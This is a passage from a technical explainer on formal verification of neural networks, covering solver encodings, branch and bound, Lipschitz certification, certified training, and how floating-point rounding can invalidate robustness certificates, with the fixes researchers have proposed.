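A verifier can also write the whole question as a system of constraints and pass it to a solver. To prove that y ≤ 2.5, it looks for an input that breaks the claim:

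- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ and y > 2.5

If no values satisfy all of these constraints, the claim is true. If the solver finds such values, x₁ and x₂ are a counterexample.

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, can split each ReLU into two cases, either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for each ReLU, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can check whether they have a solution. If both ReLUs in the example are active, y = 2x₁, so y > 2.5 would require x₁ > 1.25, which violates the first constraint. The other three combinations are infeasible for similar reasons.

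A network with n ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear constraints. It keeps z and h as separate variables, temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z), and then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

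Zhang and colleagues noted that Reluplex could still take several hours on a network of that size to find the smallest perturbation that changes the output class.

Mixed-integer linear programming expresses the choice with a variable s that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2s, h ≤ z + 2(1 − s)

The constraints force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. The solver can then maximize y directly and obtain 2.

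This encoding is closely related to linear relaxation. Suppose s may take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is CROWN's upper line. The largest y is then 3 again, and requiring s to be a whole number lowers it to 2. Solvers usually start from the relaxed problem and split on the values of s. Szász and colleagues note that some verifiers first run a faster sound method to reduce the number of integer variables. For example, if that method shows that z is never negative, the ReLU needs no s.

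Both encodings are complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many combinations of signs, and each leaves a linear problem that a solver can settle exactly if it makes no numerical errors.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap limits with case splitting:

1. Compute a limit on the output. If it proves the claim, stop.
2. Look for a counterexample. If there is one, the claim is false.
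3. Otherwise, choose an undecided ReLU, split the inputs into those with z ≥ 0 and those with z ≤ 0, and repeat the procedure on both parts.

In the example, linear relaxation initially gives 3, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits the first ReLU, whose input is x₁ + x₂.

If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0, and relaxing the second gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2

This part needs no more work. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂, and the relaxation gives

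y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

The verifier therefore splits this part again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The output is therefore at most 2 everywhere, which proves the claim. The output equals 2 at the input (1, 0), so no smaller bound holds. The proof needed three final cases instead of four because the part where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 needed only one split. In a network with hundreds of units, stopping early like this can remove an enormous number of cases.

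Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because it can, if necessary, split every ReLU. The network is then linear in each part, and linear programming finds the exact maximum and minimum, provided the verifier keeps the conditions that define each part as constraints. For example, y = 2x₁ in the part where both ReLUs are active. If the verifier uses only x₁ ≥ −1, its lower bound on y is −2. But 2x₁ is the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and neither is negative in this part, so y ≥ 0.

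β-CROWN builds these conditions into bound propagation. It is one component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that placed first in the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN runs linear relaxation on a GPU, optimizes the slopes and splits undecided units. It also adds *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. For smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer encoding instead.

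Completeness is harder to achieve with tanh because no finite number of splits makes its curve linear. Repeated splitting will eventually prove a claim that holds with some margin, but it may never decide one that holds with no margin.

Kaulen and colleagues collected figures that show how much complete verification can add in practice. The figures are for a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. When every pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, an incomplete verifier certified 51.35 per cent of the test images and a complete one certified 63.24 per cent. When the researchers retrained the network with the same settings, the new copy withstood their attacks on 68.76 per cent of the images. With changes of up to 8/255, complete verification raised the certified share only from 34.64 to 35.44 per cent.

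### Lipschitz certification

The Lipschitz constant L gives a much simpler check. A numerical network meets a tolerance δ at radius ε if Lε ≤ δ. For a classifier, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the condition

margin > Lε

for every rival class, where L bounds how quickly that margin can change. If the margin is 1.2, L is 3 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.9, so the label cannot change.

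The product of the spectral norms of all the layers' weight matrices is a valid L. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. When two inputs pass through a layer, the matrix therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most its spectral norm. The bias shifts both by the same amount, which leaves the distance unchanged, and ReLU never increases it.

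In the running example, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of √2. The output layer (1, 1) also has a spectral norm of √2, so L = 2. The output is 0 at the centre of the input box, and no input is more than √2 from the centre, so y ≤ 2√2, or about 2.83. This bound happens to be tighter than the one from linear relaxation, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The network for |x| in the first section, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a true constant of 1, but both of its layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because the calculation allows for both units being active at once, which never happens in this network.

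Even an exact global Lipschitz constant can greatly overestimate how much the output changes near a particular input. If the running example's input stays within 0.3 of (−0.5, 0), both ReLU inputs remain negative and the output is always 0. The check still allows for an output change of up to 0.6, because it has to use L = 2 everywhere.

If both of the battery network's readings are off by 0.5 °C, the input moves a distance of about 0.71. To prove the 1.3 °C bound this way, the team needs L to be at most about 1.84. The reference formula has a constant of about 1.58, so L can overestimate it by only 16 per cent. Branch and bound might still succeed on a network that fails this check.

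Power iteration, a standard method for calculating spectral norms, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can make L too small and the certificate invalid. *Gram iteration* approaches it from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then repeatedly multiplies the transposed matrix by the matrix, which squares the spectral norm each time, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and undoes the squaring with square roots. For the first layer of the running example, the successive upper bounds are 2, 1.68 and 1.54, converging to √2, or about 1.41.

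Without this refinement, the errors multiply from layer to layer. Murray found that simple closed-form bounds overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Their product was 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large, which would have made certification impossible.

The norms only have to be computed once per network. In Murray's experiments this took between a few seconds and a few minutes, after which each input took a few milliseconds to check. All the networks had been through a form of training that encourages a small Lipschitz constant. These are the results when the check assumes real arithmetic:

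| Task | Radius | Correct (%) | Certified robust (%) | Certified and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.74 | 95.40 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.10 | 83.65 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour images) | 0.141 | 57.74 | 46.12 | 35.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 0.1 | 71.91 | 82.88 | 62.69 |

On the HIGGS data, more test points are certified as robust than are classified correctly. About 20 per cent of all test points are certified but misclassified (the second-to-last column minus the last).

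On CIFAR-10, attacks showed that at least 33.4 per cent of the test points were not robust. For another 20.5 per cent, the check could not certify robustness and the attacks could not disprove it. Murray takes this as a sign that the global constant is loose for this network.

### How hard verification is in general

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and a computer can check a proposed one by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

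ReLU networks are hard to verify because they can encode logical formulas. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then "x₁ or x₂" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. "Not x" is 1 − x. Other units can check that each input is 0 or 1, since for x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A network can therefore represent a large logical formula, and a complete verifier would have to decide whether any inputs make the formula true.

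This result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. The difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose the battery network has two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU changes sign along a line in the plane of inputs, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 300 lines, that is 45,151 pieces, which a computer can easily check. In general, 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ sign combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but almost none of them can occur with only two inputs. An image classifier with thousands of inputs has no similarly small limit, although Katz and colleagues found that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs.

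The result also does not rule out fast incomplete methods. IBP, for example, runs quickly on any network but sometimes fails to prove a true claim.

*Quantised* networks, which store their values as whole numbers with few bits, appear to be harder to verify in the worst case than real-arithmetic networks, even though they have finitely many inputs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying them is *PSPACE-hard* if the proof has to reproduce every rounding step and the property is a formula about individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. Some quantised networks are still easy to verify. One with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a user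 can test them all.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to certify. For x between −1 and 1, both of these return x:

- ReLU(x + 1) − 1
- 3 ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x + 1) − 1

IBP gives the exact range of −1 to 1 for the first, but −5 to 5 for the second, because it doesn't account for the two large terms mostly cancelling. *Certified training* adjusts the weights to make the limits tighter.

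Ordinary training reduces the network's loss, a measure of its error, on the training inputs. Robust training tries to reduce the largest loss in a ball around each of them. Adversarial training estimates this largest loss by searching the ball for an input with a high loss. The search can miss the worst input, so the estimate may be too low. Certified training uses bound propagation to calculate a value that is at least as large as the largest loss, and reduces that value.

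IBP works surprisingly well for this purpose. Its limits can be weak for general networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a network can adapt during training until these limits become tight. Training usually starts with the ordinary loss and a small radius, then gradually increases the radius.

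Newer methods combine certified and adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR places a smaller box around a bad input found by an attack and propagates only that box. The resulting loss no longer covers the whole ball, but the final certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned these methods systematically and compared the results. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* counts an image only if a verifier proves that the network gives it the correct label under every permitted change. The table shows one of the settings they found for each method:

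| Images and permitted change | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 71.40 | 55.54 |
| | SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| | SABR | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 | 20.79 |
| | SABR | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | 30.67 |

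According to Kaulen and colleagues, certified training generally produces far lower clean accuracy than conventional training, and the loss grows with the radius of permitted change. With MTL-IBP, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from about 80 to 54 per cent when the radius rises from 2/255 to 8/255. At the larger radius, the newer methods barely improve certified accuracy over plain IBP, which dates from 2018.

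These percentages are probably too high because the researchers chose training settings on the same test images used for the final scores. They call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it, as is usual in the field, to make their results comparable with earlier work. When they chose the settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

Certifying the finished networks also took a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change how the settings compared.

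All of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the training method needs to change to suit numerical tasks. Classifier training assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, but the correct number usually varies within it. A loss that compares every output in the ball with the answer at its centre would therefore penalize even a perfect network. The loss should instead compare each output with the reference value for that input, which is possible only if the reference is known throughout the ball.

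## Floating-point execution: refuted certificates and repaired proofs

The proofs in the previous section assume exact real arithmetic. Rounding in either the verifier's calculations or the deployed network's can invalidate them.

Suppose a classifier with one input x outputs 3x − 1 and chooses its label by the sign. The label at x = 0 stays the same up to a distance of 1/3. A verifier that computes this distance in single precision certifies a radius of 0.33333334, because the nearest single-precision number to 1/3 is slightly too large. At x = 0.33333334 the exact output is positive, so the certified radius is wrong even if the network computes without rounding.

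Bollig's maximum network has the opposite problem, since its formula is right for all real numbers but the single-precision program can be wrong. More careful arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof is about the real-number formula and the program computes a different function.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Verifiers that handle rounding carefully usually aim only for theoretical soundness.

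### Refuted certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, made the first systematic search for false certificates. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and passes it to a commercial solver that computes in double precision. The networks were small, adversarially trained image classifiers that ran in single precision.

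The researchers took 32 test images from each of two datasets and darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then looked inside the certified ball for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, which are layers that slide a small grid of weights across an image:

| Implementation | False certificates, MNIST (of 32) | False certificates, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
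|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, library default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 cases, 82 produced a false certificate. The Winograd method, which runs faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, failed most often. A network's certificate can therefore hold on one software library and fail on another.

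The darkened images lie at the edge of what MIPVerify can certify, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. CROWN, the linear relaxation method, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify images so close to the limit, where rounding could matter.

According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver to obtain wrong certificates in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Verifiers that use only bound propagation do not have this weakness.

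Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, also studied errors in computing the certificate, but they used unmodified test images. They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact certified radius:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

They trained 45 such classifiers, one for each pair of digits in MNIST. For one image of a 1, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, but a slightly smaller change, of size 333.6087764918924, changed the label to 0. The search found such cases for 44 of the 45 classifiers, and for the most vulnerable classifier it succeeded on 23.24 per cent of the images.

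However, the size of each change was itself rounded. When the researchers used a guaranteed upper limit on the size instead, the search succeeded for only 11 classifiers, and on at most 0.16 per cent of the images.

Jin and colleagues tested neural networks using only the rounded sizes of changes already known to alter the label. Each test asked the verifier to certify a radius equal to one of these sizes, which made the tests as hard as possible. By this measure, β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a classifier with a single hidden unit. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.83 per cent, on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units. Because the sizes were rounded, some of the changes may lie just outside the certified ball, so the counts may include true certificates.

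Rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the values, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The verifier then reports the lower limit of the radius. For the classifier 3x − 1, this gives 0.33333331, which is safe. With this change, their attacks on random linear classifiers no longer succeeded.

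Szász and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including complete verifiers that use mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, and incomplete ones that use bound propagation. None was practically sound, because each gave certificates that did not cover some number format or order of additions. All of Zombori's and Szász's tests, and some of Murray's, used networks that the researchers had deliberately altered. These tests show that a real-arithmetic certificate gives little protection against a dishonest supplier, but they do not show how often ordinary networks fail.

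### Why a bound on the exact sum is not enough

Szász and colleagues make their theoretical argument with sums alone. Consider this one in single precision:

1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24

Evaluated from left to right, the sum is exact at every step and equals 2. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in this order gets [2, 2], which is theoretically sound and as tight as possible. But if the deployed program starts with 2^24 and then adds the two ones separately, each addition rounds back to 2^24, and the final result is 0, which is outside the interval.

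If the verifier had used the second order, its final interval would have covered both results. With outward rounding, the interval would be 2^24 to 2^24 + 2 after the first addition, 2^24 to 2^24 + 4 after the second, and 0 to 4 at the end.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the program always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier follows that order. If the order can vary, the verifier's lower bound is safe if it uses the order that gives the smallest floating-point result, and its upper bound is safe if it uses the order that gives the largest. But when the program may use any order, the verifier's interval can miss a possible result for some choices of numbers and order. CROWN and DeepPoly can fail in the same way because they reduce to interval arithmetic when adding constants.

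Trying every order is impractical. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a unit in a network often adds hundreds. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers in decreasing order, whether by value or by absolute value, does not always give the smallest result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, like a closely related problem.

The user may not know which orders are possible, because they can change with the available memory and the batch size.

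### How often rounding matters in ordinary networks

CROWN's results on the darkened images suggested that loose bounds might protect incomplete verifiers from rounding. Murray tested this idea on the Lipschitz certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), which is written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

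Murray first looked for any counterexample at all. The search started from a test image, crossed the boundary between two classes, and then narrowed in on the boundary by repeated halving. It found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers and each number format:

| Number format | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Half precision (16-bit) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
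| Double precision (64-bit) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Exact arithmetic confirmed every distance and every certificate, so these are genuine false certificates. Loose bounds therefore do not make a verifier sound.

A second search used certified test images at the radii researchers normally report for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). It looked for another image within the radius, with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, that the single-precision network classified differently. It found none for any of the three networks.

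A certificate fails only if rounding errors exceed the slack left by the check. In the earlier Lipschitz example, the margin of 1.2 could fall by at most 0.9, which leaves 0.3. The rounding errors in the margins at the original and changed inputs would have to total more than 0.3 to change the label. In practice they would have to be larger still, because a global Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how far the margin falls.

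Someone who certifies an ordinary single-precision classifier at a radius like 0.3 has little reason to worry that rounding will make the certificate false. This is weaker than a proof because the search may have missed counterexamples. It also depends on the rounding errors being tiny, which a real-arithmetic certifier does not check. The margin is much smaller in half precision, where the largest radius in the table is about a sixteenth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius.

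### Bounding the deployed network

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding. In exact arithmetic, the program (x + 2^24) − 2^24 returns x. In single precision, it returns 0 for x = 1 and 2 for the next representable input, about 1.0000001. The output jumps by 2 at this point, however small the change in input.

Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and separately bounds the *deviation*, the difference between the deployed and real-arithmetic values. The starting point is the standard model of floating-point error for one operation:

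computed result = exact result × (1 + δ) + η

Here δ is at most the unit roundoff u in absolute value. The term η matters only for products and quotients very close to zero, and in single precision it is at most 2^−150.

Most of a network's work consists of dot products, in which a unit multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. For n terms, the model gives

error ≤ γₙ (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

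plus a tiny allowance for η. When nu is small, γₙ is roughly nu. The limit holds for every order of additions, so nobody has to find the worst one.

For example, take the weights (17, 15, −20) and inputs (19, 17, 28), and suppose every operation rounds to bfloat16, where u = 1/256. The exact products are 323, 255 and −560, which add up to 18. In bfloat16:

- 323 rounds to 324, while 255 and −560 are exact.
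- From left to right, 324 + 255 = 579 rounds to 580, and 580 − 560 = 20.
- In another order, 324 − 560 = −236, and −236 + 255 = 19.

The absolute values of the products add up to 1,138, and γ₃ is about 0.0118, so the error is at most about 13.4. The actual errors are 2 and 1. This bound is large compared with the answer because large terms nearly cancel. In single precision, the bound would be about 0.0002.

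To extend this to a whole layer, let D be a limit on the deviation of the layer's inputs and r a limit on their length in exact arithmetic. ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and ‖|W|‖ is the same norm after making every weight positive. For ReLU layers, leaving out the tiny η terms, Murray's limit is

new D = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) D + κ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖

where κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The first term is the old deviation after passing through the layer, and the others are new rounding errors. The extra power in κ accounts for adding the bias b. The calculation starts with D = 0 because the deployed network receives its input exactly, and the limit on length becomes ‖W‖r + ‖b‖ after each layer.

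The battery team could prove how far its network's estimate moves in real arithmetic but had only tested the effect of rounding, so it needs a calculation of this kind. As an invented example, suppose the network has two inputs, 300 hidden ReLUs and no biases. The hidden layer has ‖W‖ = 1.5 and ‖|W|‖ = 2, and both norms are 1.2 for the output layer.

1. The readings are at most 60 and 45 °C in size, so the input's length is at most 75.
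2. In single precision, κ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the hidden layer. Its deviation is at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ × 2 × 75, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the length of its output is at most 112.5.
3. For the output layer, κ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The final deviation is at most 1.2 × 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 1.2 × 112.5, or about 0.0025 °C.

The network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so an error of 0.5 °C in each reading moves the exact estimate by at most 1.27 °C. The deployed estimate moves by at most 1.27 + 2 × 0.0025, or about 1.28 °C, which is below the team's limit of 1.5 °C. This bound holds for all single-precision readings in the domain.

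If every operation rounds to bfloat16, the same calculation gives a deviation of up to about 308 °C. This limit is valid but too large to be useful. The real error would probably be far smaller, but the worst case grows very quickly once nu exceeds 1, and here nu is 300/256. Murray's certifier rejects networks with such layers.

The error model also fails if a number becomes too large for the format and overflows to infinity. Before bounding each layer's deviation, the certifier therefore checks that no product or sum in that layer can overflow for any input in the ball. This check uses the deviation bound from the previous layer, so the certifier does both calculations one layer at a time.

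For a classifier, the ordinary Lipschitz check requires the margin to exceed Lε. Murray's check requires

computed margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every rival class. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input in the ball. The proof moves from the computed margin at the original input to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the changed input, and finally to the computed margin there. These steps can reduce the margin by at most E₁, Lε and E₂.

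E₁ and E₂ come from worst-case bounds at every layer, so they can be much larger than the real errors. Murray reduces them with measurements made before deployment. The certifier runs the network on the same input in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values differ from the double-precision ones. It then adds a proven bound on the error of the double-precision run. The lengths of the values in that run also give tighter bounds for the surrounding ball.

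### What the stricter check costs

The table gives the percentage of test points that were both certified and correctly classified, at the same radius before and after the change:

| Task | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
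| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The stricter check rejected every false certificate from Murray's searches. On most tasks it lowered the result by only a few percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the result by more than half, and measurements then recovered part of the loss.

Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the allowance for perturbations grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have many pixels, so the norm of the input is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. This ratio, rather than the size of the network, explains the CIFAR-10 result, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

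Width has some effect. On HIGGS, increasing the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements recovered about four-fifths of that loss.

The number format matters more. In double precision, the stricter check certified the same points as the real-arithmetic check, but in half precision it certified none.

Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that includes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. To Murray's knowledge, ERAN is the only other public verifier that covers floating-point execution and has handled networks of this size. ERAN's standard single-precision mode also does its own analysis in single precision, which makes its bounds very loose. Murray therefore built a more favourable version that analyses the network in double precision and deliberately undercounts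 some of the network's rounding errors. These are the percentages certified and correct:

| Task | Murray, with measurements | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, favourable version | ERAN, standard single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
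| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

ERAN adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up as it works back through the layers. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the margin at the end. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while the favourable version of ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

ERAN's task in this comparison should have been easier, because it certified a smaller set of changes, a box inside Murray's ball. But all the networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method, so the results might differ for networks trained with IBP or adversarial training.

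### What the machine has checked

Murray wrote the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The proofs cover the deviation limits, the overflow conditions, the stricter check and its measured versions, and the calculation of the spectral norms. They take some standard properties of spectral norms as axioms.

The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that Rocq has not checked, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate even though the theorem is right. Murray tested part of the program by reproducing the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on three networks. Murray also used generative AI to develop the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but people must still check that the definitions and theorems describe the intended problem.

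Some deployments also fall outside the checked theory. The Rocq proofs fix one order of additions, although the underlying error bound holds for any order. They also assume that the computer keeps extremely small numbers, but Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces them with zero in single precision. A pen-and-paper extension covers this case. The theory does not yet include rounding from functions such as tanh or from fused operations, which combine several steps in one. The dot-product bound doesn't directly cover the Winograd method, which computes different products.

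### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* certifies a classifier by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common label. If the leading label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q, the certified radius is

½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 1.28. The probabilities are estimates from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

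The proof assumes continuous Gaussian noise, which makes nearby inputs hard to tell apart, but a computer can produce only finitely many noise values. Suppose these values are all multiples of a tiny step. If the original input is also a multiple of that step, so is every noisy copy. With exact addition, an input half a step away would never produce a multiple of the step, so a classifier could use this difference to tell the two inputs apart perfectly.

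Voráček and Hein (*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, 2022) give an example where the certified radius is 1.26 but an input 0.8 away is classified differently. They also obtained false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their repair applies to quantised inputs, such as images with a fixed set of pixel values, and assumes only a fair source of random bits. It is essentially as fast as the usual method and gives very similar certificates on the image classifiers they tested.

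Jin and colleagues also attacked randomised smoothing. With 100 noisy samples per prediction, the attack succeeded on up to 21.11 per cent of certified images, although the stated failure probability was 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 samples and the same noise, the success rate fell to 4.79 per cent. Taking more samples does not make arithmetic more precise, so much of the effect probably came from sampling error. The attack tried 1,000 nearby inputs per image, which gave the label many chances to change by luck, and Jin and colleagues did not separate sampling error from floating-point error.

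### Other repairs

Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code and avoids rounding by using exact fractions. However, they define robustness for a network that computes with real numbers, so the certifier's guarantee does not cover floating-point execution. With exact fractions, computing the spectral norm of the first CIFAR-10 layer alone took tens of hours. Murray's version computed all the norms for that network in 19.5 seconds by using double precision and adding a proven allowance for rounding. Its guarantee covers floating-point execution, but its code is not verified.

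Mixed-integer verifiers could use an exact solver, but Jia and Rinard say this would probably be too slow. The steps that turn the network into constraints would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard consider it more practical to round all bounds outwards and account for the network's rounding errors. FMIPVerify, a 2024 verifier, combines mixed-integer programming with intervals that cover floating-point execution. According to Murray, its developers tested it only on images of 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

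Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and check it with a general program verifier that models each floating-point operation. This can reveal problems that real-arithmetic methods miss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that SoftSign, a smooth activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes does in single precision. But Murray reports that the largest networks in that paper's benchmark had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in Murray's own tests, and that the verifiers solved few of the benchmark problems.

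Fixed-point networks avoid much of the difficulty by storing values as multiples of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard suggest choosing the steps so that every exact sum is a multiple of some number larger than twice the possible rounding error. For example, if sums are multiples of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum on any hardware. But the network has to work with these coarser values, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied how to train such networks much less. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verification can also be harder in the worst case.

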